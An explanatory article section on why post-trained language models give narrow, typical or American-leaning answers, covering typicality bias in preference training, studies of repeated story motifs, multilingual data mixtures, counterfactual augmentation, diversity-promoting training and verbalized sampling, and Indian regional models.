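To test whether the reasoning that Think writes before each answer causes the sameness, researchers suppressed that reasoning. Accuracy fell on many tasks, but diversity hardly changed, so the narrowing is in the model's weights.

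Models differ in how much their output narrows and when. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on some datasets, some models' answers vary more than the human answers they should match.

### How preference training sharpens a distribution

Many methods of preference training reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Call the starting model's probabilities p_ref and the trained model's π. For a given prompt, the training maximises

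average reward − β × KL(π‖p_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the same measure of distance between distributions that the survey studies use. The best possible solution gives each answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

where r(y) is the reward and ∝ means "is proportional to". If all answers earn the same reward, the last factor is the same for all of them and the probabilities stay as they were. The penalty alone therefore doesn't narrow anything.

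The situation changes if raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They measure how typical a text is by its probability under a base model, and write the reward as

r(y) = true quality of y + α × ln p_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Since exp(α ln p ÷ β) equals p to the power α/β, the solution becomes

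π(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

Among equally good answers, the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the base model's raised to a power, and any typicality bias makes that power greater than 1. Suppose a base model compares time to a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 10%. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the three percentages and rescaling them to total 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2% for the trained model. Halving the base model's temperature would have the same effect, but training changes the weights, so the effect remains when the user samples at a temperature of 1.

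To test whether raters have this bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. People tended to rate the more typical response in a pair as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 or 0.65 ± 0.07, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

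This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it doesn't establish the power. The estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't simply insert 0.57. Equally correct responses can also differ in clarity, and if clear writing tends to be more predictable, some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for clear writing.

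The formula also does not explain the fine-tuning stage, where both Fortier and colleagues and Karouzos and colleagues found much of the narrowing. Typicality bias could still contribute indirectly, because other models generated much of the fine-tuning data, and raters' preferences had already shaped many of those models. The formula also does not describe the last stage of Olmo 3's training, which used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

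### Which answer, and how strongly

Sharpening makes a favourite answer more common, but it can't change which answer is the favourite. Much of the disagreement about sameness goes away once we separate how common the favourite is from which answer it is. Llama 3.1 already favoured the river before fine-tuning when the prompt resembled a request to an assistant. Fine-tuning and preference training then strengthened that preference and extended it to ordinary prompts.

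American spelling also fits this account, since Nayeem and Rafiei found a preference for it in base models and a stronger one after post-training. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly proposes that models get their tendency to use em dashes from pretraining, and that later training determines how often they use them. Its evidence is that the rates differ widely between companies' models, but the companies' pretraining data may differ too.

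Post-training can make a preference extremely strong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had models choose among options that should have been equally likely, and over 94% of the calls produced the same option. In some cases, the top option was more than a million times as likely as the next (a gap of over 14 on a natural-log scale). Doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. The paper links this failure to choose evenly to post-training on instructions.

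But later training sometimes also determines which answer is most common. Olmo 3's base model tended to compare time to a thief, while all of the published sample answers from its post-trained versions compare time to a river. Llama 3.1's base model most often compared nostalgia to a time machine, but after fine-tuning it preferred a photograph. These are all familiar images that a model could have learned from the web, so post-training seems here to have made the models favour different comparisons that they already knew from pretraining.

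Stories about lighthouse keepers are harder to explain this way. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Just over half contained the word "lighthouse", more than a quarter had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 such words. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of contemporary novels, and was also rare in the web fiction that Olmo 3 trained on, so a majority in the pretraining corpus can't explain why the name appears so often.

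The 11 words were somewhat more common in Olmo 3's post-training data, but only 3,053 of its 78,958 stories contained any of them. Much of the rest was fan fiction, crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and sexual material, which would leave gentle, generic stories as the safe choice. They didn't retrain a model without the lighthouse stories, so this remains a guess.

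The sharpening formula shows how such a guess could be right. Suppose a lighthouse story starts with a probability of 1%, but its reward is higher than that of every other story by five times β. Its weight is then multiplied by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60%. A difference in reward can therefore make a rare answer the default, while a preference for typical text can only strengthen answers that were already common. Differences in reward probably also explain more of the balanced answers to controversial questions, since Lake and colleagues' base model mostly answered yes or no.

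The tests of sentence probabilities found only small and inconsistent changes in stereotypes after post-training, so the narrowing of answers doesn't seem to strengthen every association equally. But part of this contrast may come from comparing sentence probabilities with free answers, which are very different measurements. A proper comparison would track both stereotypes and sameness in the same stories, from the base model through each later stage.

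Post-training can also make models less like people in ways that have little to do with variety or stereotypes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small (0.07 to 0.14 standard deviations), but they grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next.

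### How far the results reach

Yahia and colleagues tested no model with more than 13 billion parameters, and the largest model in the pronoun experiment had seven billion. The fine-tuning experiments on sameness used one eight-billion-parameter model, five topics and about a thousand training examples, whereas a commercial assistant may be trained on millions. A single river metaphor might matter much less in a dataset of that size, or the dataset might contain hundreds of such metaphors.

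Instruction data and chatbot replies can now enter a model's training before post-training begins, so a habit found in a new base model does not necessarily come from ordinary human writing.

Outsiders can't run these comparisons on the assistants most people use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the base models behind their current products or the data from either stage of training.

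## What reduces these patterns, and at what cost?

Developers can change the corpus, the post-training or the way people use the finished model. Changing the corpus costs the most, because the model must be pretrained again. Later remedies are cheaper, but most only change how the model uses what it has already learned.

### More text in scarce languages

Some languages have little text online, so developers often train on the same text several times. One common rule is to sample each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to the power 1/τ, which is the temperature formula applied to languages instead of tokens. When τ is 3.3, a language with 100 times as much text as another gets only about four times as many training tokens.

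Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, measured how adding languages to the training data affects a model's English. They trained models with three billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, kept English at 40%, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss on English text was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When the researchers upweighted the rare languages, the loss rose from 2.675 to 2.707, which makes the average English token about 3% less probable. English benchmark scores were also 5.5 to 7.5 points lower with upweighting, but most of that gap was already there with 25 languages, so it didn't come from adding more.

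In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used 774 training runs and found that adding languages tended to raise the loss in each one, compared with a model trained on that language alone, though the increase was smaller in larger models. The English result is compatible with this, because Foroutan and colleagues started from a mixture that already had 25 other languages. For Hindi and Swahili, repeating the same text brought less and less improvement. Cutting English to make room for other languages could also hurt those languages, since English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages.

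Both studies measure how well a model predicts text, so a model could improve at Swahili by this measure and still write as if its users live in America.

### Translated and generated text

Models can generate training text for languages in which people haven't written enough. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, generated about 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. They continued training a small Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 30% of them in Indian languages. The version with generated text scored about the same as one with Indian web text, though it was slightly better at judging sentiment and worse at recognising paraphrases (0.736 against 0.782).

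Generated text can supply volume, but models produced about 70% of this corpus by reworking English web documents for Indian readers. Another 10% was translated directly from English. Some of the source documents were about India, but the technique meant to fill gaps in coverage of Indian topics produced only 0.13 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the total.

The generated text also contained stereotypes. Manoj and colleagues measured whether, for example, Hindu and Muslim terms differed in how closely they were associated with positive and negative words, where 0 means no difference. For religion in textbook-style Hindi, the effect was 1.43 in the source documents and 1.14 in the generated text, which is lower but still strong. In a separate trial, replacing about 20 stereotyped examples per term lowered the effect only from 1.34 to 1.29. The replacements were also stereotypes, but reversed,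 linking Islamic terms with good qualities and Hindu terms with bad ones.

### Filters and swapped genders

Retraining a model to test every change to a corpus takes a lot of computation, so Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, used small models. A BabyLM is trained on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. Training each one took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with over 500 for BERT, the standard model it imitates. The researchers measured bias by averaging scores on the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet benchmarks.

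One experiment used a stricter filter to drop toxic or hateful sentences, which made up about 3.4% of the corpus. This significantly reduced bias and slightly lowered performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance equally but reduced bias less, so the content of the dropped sentences mattered. When Llama 3.3 rewrote the toxic sentences instead, performance rose slightly but bias fell surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced Llama's own biases.

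Harm filters can remove a group's own writing along with insults to it, a drawback that this test couldn't reveal. C4's filter for rude words removed an especially large share of documents labelled as African American Language.

Trhlik and colleagues also tested counterfactual augmentation. For every sentence with a gendered word, such as "She works as a nurse", they added a copy with the gender reversed ("He works as a nurse"), which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. Bias grew during training on the original corpus, but adding the swapped copies largely prevented this. The model learned more slowly at first, though its final performance was close to the original model's. Duplicating random sentences instead caused the same drop in performance but reduced bias only slightly. The swapped corpus gave consistent results across four random seeds, which matters because some differences between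 data recipes have been no larger than chance would produce.

If gendered sentences are as common in Olmo 3's corpus, the copies would add about 3.5 trillion tokens to its 5.9 trillion, which would be a serious expense. A less expensive variant uses a model to randomly swap references to gender and race within the existing text. This reduced bias more than adding copies did and slightly improved performance, but it requires running the model over the whole corpus.

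BabyLMs are better at scoring sentences than at writing stories, so the experiment can't show whether generated stories would stop casting Marisol as the cleaner. Swapping pronouns in OLMo 2's training data also reduced bias, which suggests that the method carries over to models that generate text. But swaps produce some nonsense ("He gave birth to twins"), and they can't add what a corpus lacks, such as the missing dishes of Trinidad.

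### Keeping variety through post-training

Post-training usually teaches a model how to answer but also narrows what it writes about. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. Before pretraining, another model labels each chunk of text with short tags for details such as topic, setting and people. The new model learns to produce the tags and then the text. During fine-tuning, each example includes tags, but the training algorithm ignores the model's errors in predicting them. The model therefore learns to write better answers for a given set of tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When somebody asks for a story, the model first generates tags such as "Baghdad" and then writes a story to fit them.

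The table shows how varied the models' stories were, measured by average entropy across eight features such as the setting and the main character's name.

| Model | 0.6B parameters | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Fine-tuning with tags | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

The tags closed 85% of the gap in the largest model and 73% and 56% in the two smaller ones. Average accuracy on standard tests stayed within 1.4 points of ordinary fine-tuning. The main drawback is that the tags have to be included from the start. When Springer and colleagues added them only during fine-tuning, diversity stayed close to the ordinary level, so the method can't fix a model already trained without them. They also didn't add preference training, which further reduces diversity in many models.

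A company with a finished model could use reinforcement learning instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes a method called MoDA. During training, the model receives each prompt six times, with instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". A reward model scores each answer for quality. Any answer that passes a threshold, based on the original model's answers to that prompt, earns an extra reward for being far in meaning from the most similar of the other five. The threshold is essential, because a version rewarded only for diversity gave the most varied answers but its accuracy collapsed.

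In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. Larger tests measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between answers, and the results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

| Task | Reasoning | Diversity, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
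| Open-ended prompts | off | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| Open-ended prompts | on | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Scientific hypotheses | off | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Scientific hypotheses | on | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for research papers | off | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Ideas for research papers | on | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

With reasoning on, some of this looks like over-correction. Diversity reached 0.909 on a fourth set of prompts, from the collection that produced the river metaphors, so two answers to the same prompt had almost nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues found similarity about that low between answers to different prompts, although they used another embedding model.

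The published examples also suggest that one repeated pattern can replace another. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model answered *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different books, but four had "night" in the title, and one was a Michael Connelly thriller that hardly fits the request.

Preference training can be adjusted too. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews several such methods, including DivPO, which marks rare but good answers as preferred. In MoDA's comparison, with reasoning off, DivPO raised diversity on the same collection of prompts from 0.132 to 0.274, while MoDA reached 0.482.

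### Training on many people's answers

More variety is an improvement only if people's answers really are more varied than the model's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* therefore uses people's answers as the standard. The researchers fine-tuned four models of two to four billion parameters on responses to three large opinion surveys. They then calculated

R = chance that two of the model's answers match ÷ chance that two people's answers match

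In the valley with the proposed dam, 60% of residents care most about jobs, 25% about cost and 15% about the graves. Two residents picked at random agree with probability 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.15², or 0.445. If a model answers "jobs" 90% of the time and "cost" the rest, two of its answers match with probability 0.82. R, the ratio of the model's probability to the residents', is then 1.84. Three of the four models started with a median R between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough survey data, all four ended close to 1.

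The group repeated the test on programming problems, where the models' starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means that a model's solutions vary more than people's do, so a remedy that always adds variety would have widened that gap. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the ratio towards 1 whether it started above or below.

However, an R of 1 doesn't guarantee the right opinions. A model that devoted 60% of its answers to the graves and 15% to jobs would also score 1. The method also needs real answers from many people to similar questions. Surveys provide these answers for abortion but not for a local dam.

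### Asking for several answers

Users can get some variety back without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues, who measured raters' preference for typical text, recommend asking the model for five responses sampled from the full range of possible answers, each with its probability, a method they call verbalized sampling. The idea is that a model gives the most typical joke when asked for one, but something closer to the range of jokes it learned in pretraining when asked for a distribution.

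Verbalized sampling made answers to creative writing prompts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. After preference training, a version of Llama 3.1 70B kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompts and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. People also rated pairs of texts produced with verbalized sampling as more dissimilar, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
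|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list accounted for nearly all of the increase in variety. Asking for probabilities as well, as verbalized sampling does, made more difference for poems and stories. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her partner's bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a departing friend, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses at the turntables.

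Quality fell somewhat with the basic version of the prompt, mostly in smaller models, and it also fell when the list was too long. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as small ones. But this method tends to restore the corpus's proportions, including its imbalances. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 name American states with probabilities, the averages closely matched how often each state appears in a pretraining corpus. That is better than always answering "California", but places rarely mentioned online will still rarely appear. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* adds that methods for varying a small set of answers start to produce repeats in a long search.

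Raising the temperature is simpler but less effective. Springer and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of ordinary fine-tuned models' stories and, past a certain point, added no diversity. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that diversity scores are misleading when many outputs are poor. Changing individual tokens often produces only a paraphrase of the same answer, so *Intent Factored Generation* has the model choose keywords or a summary first and raises the temperature at that stage.

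Consulting a second model also helps, but in the multilingual comparison with human volunteers it closed only about half of the gap. It also requires paying for two models, which may have learned from much the same text.

### When nobody asks

All these methods require somebody to notice that the answer could have been different. A person who gets one good river metaphor has no reason to ask for four more. MoDA has the same weakness, because the model returns to its standard behaviour when the prompt contains no role number.

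A company could request five answers and show the user only one, but it would pay for about five times as much text. Picking the answer at random would give different users different metaphors, while always picking the most probable one would bring back the river metaphor.

The Melbourne parent needs the one school calendar that applies to their family, so a list of five with probabilities wouldn't help. The assistant should ask where the family lives, or at least say that it is assuming the United States. Too many such questions would be tiresome, so a developer has to decide when a wrong guess would cause enough trouble to justify asking.

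Users who do name a place or a variety of English may still get only part of what they want. GPT-4o, for example, kept many American features in its British answers. Users may also get a caricature. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025) had Indian participants write short essays with suggestions from Sarvam-M, a model built for India. When the system prompt said that the user was Indian, the first food, festival or public figure the model suggested was always Indian, but the descriptions read like a tourist brochure, with "spices that tell a story" and "contentment in every bite".

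### Do regional models change more than the language?

Sarvam-M is one of many models that companies have built for a particular country or language. Agarwal and colleagues compared six Indian models with five global ones, using 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, they calculated

tilt = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

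If a model's answers have a similarity of 0.5 to Indians' and 0.6 to Americans', and the two countries' answers have a similarity of 0.55 to each other, the model's tilt is (0.5 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.55), or −0.22, on a scale from −1 (fully American) to 1 (fully Indian). Sarvam-M's average tilt was about −0.22, further towards the United States than that of Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from. None of the models leaned significantly towards India. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30% of Indians said "very good" and 17% said "very bad", while Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98%.

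That example also shows why matching opinion is a debatable goal, since many people would prefer Sarvam-M's answer. Factual questions avoid this problem, but regional training didn't help much on them either. In four comparisons between an Indian model and the global model it was built from, accuracy on questions about Indian customs fell in three and rose by about three points in one. On questions about Indian etiquette, such as whether to pass the salt with the left hand, guessing would get 33% right, Sarvam-M got 35% and Mistral got 61%.

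In the writing study of 115 people, essays written with Sarvam-M were slightly closer to unassisted Indian writing than essays written with GPT-4o (0.575 against 0.559). Sarvam-M tended to suggest Diwali where GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. One participant who chose India's Independence Day got a suggestion to celebrate with a barbecue.

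Agarwal and colleagues blame the data. Most of the Indian models are global models with some extra training, often on instructions machine-translated from English, so they are a poor test of how much a large corpus by Indian writers could help. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company appears to have trained from scratch, also leaned towards American opinion, so local ownership isn't enough to prevent that lean.

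*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* cites a comparison by Karinshak and others in which Chinese and American models each partly reflected the values of their home culture. Training text could explain this, but so could company policy.

### Who chooses the target?

Better data would have to come from people, who may not want to give it. Agarwal and colleagues propose that local organisations and universities keep small collections of examples and norms, and that the community decide what to record and who may use it. Archives and data trusts already work this way in some places. Communities would also have the right to refuse, so they could choose to remain scarce in the training data. The researchers didn't test a model built on such a collection.

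Even with consent, someone has to decide what the output should look like, and choosing a remedy often settles this without any discussion.

| Remedy | What it moves the output towards |
|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies | Men and women equally often in each context |
| Tags or verbalized sampling | The proportions of the pretraining corpus |
| Fine-tuning on a survey | The people who answered the survey |
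| MoDA's numbered roles | Acceptable answers that are as different as possible |

In a hospital story, equal shares would make half the surgeons women, whatever the real figure is, while the corpus's proportions might keep Marisol as a cleaner. MoDA would vary the cast, but it would count only stories that a reward model scored highly enough, and such models have given lower scores to text converted into African American Language. The standards of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues defined can help a developer match the target to the task, but they don't settle whose idea of a good hospital story to use, and at present the developer usually decides.

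### Testing a remedy

A useful test measures the default, the requested alternative and the quality of the answers together. A tester would ask the school-year question many times without a location and record which countries the answers assume, then add "in Melbourne" and check the dates. Parents in several countries would rate how useful both sets of answers are. An assistant that picked a country at random would look unbiased on the first measure, but parents would find it useless. Checking only the Melbourne answers could miss an assistant that still gives American dates when no location is specified.

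All three measurements should use the same model with the same settings. In its main comparison, *Forty Shades of Blue* measured diversity using prompts with role numbers and accuracy using prompts without them. With reasoning off, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, but this was measured on different answers from the ones that had become more varied.
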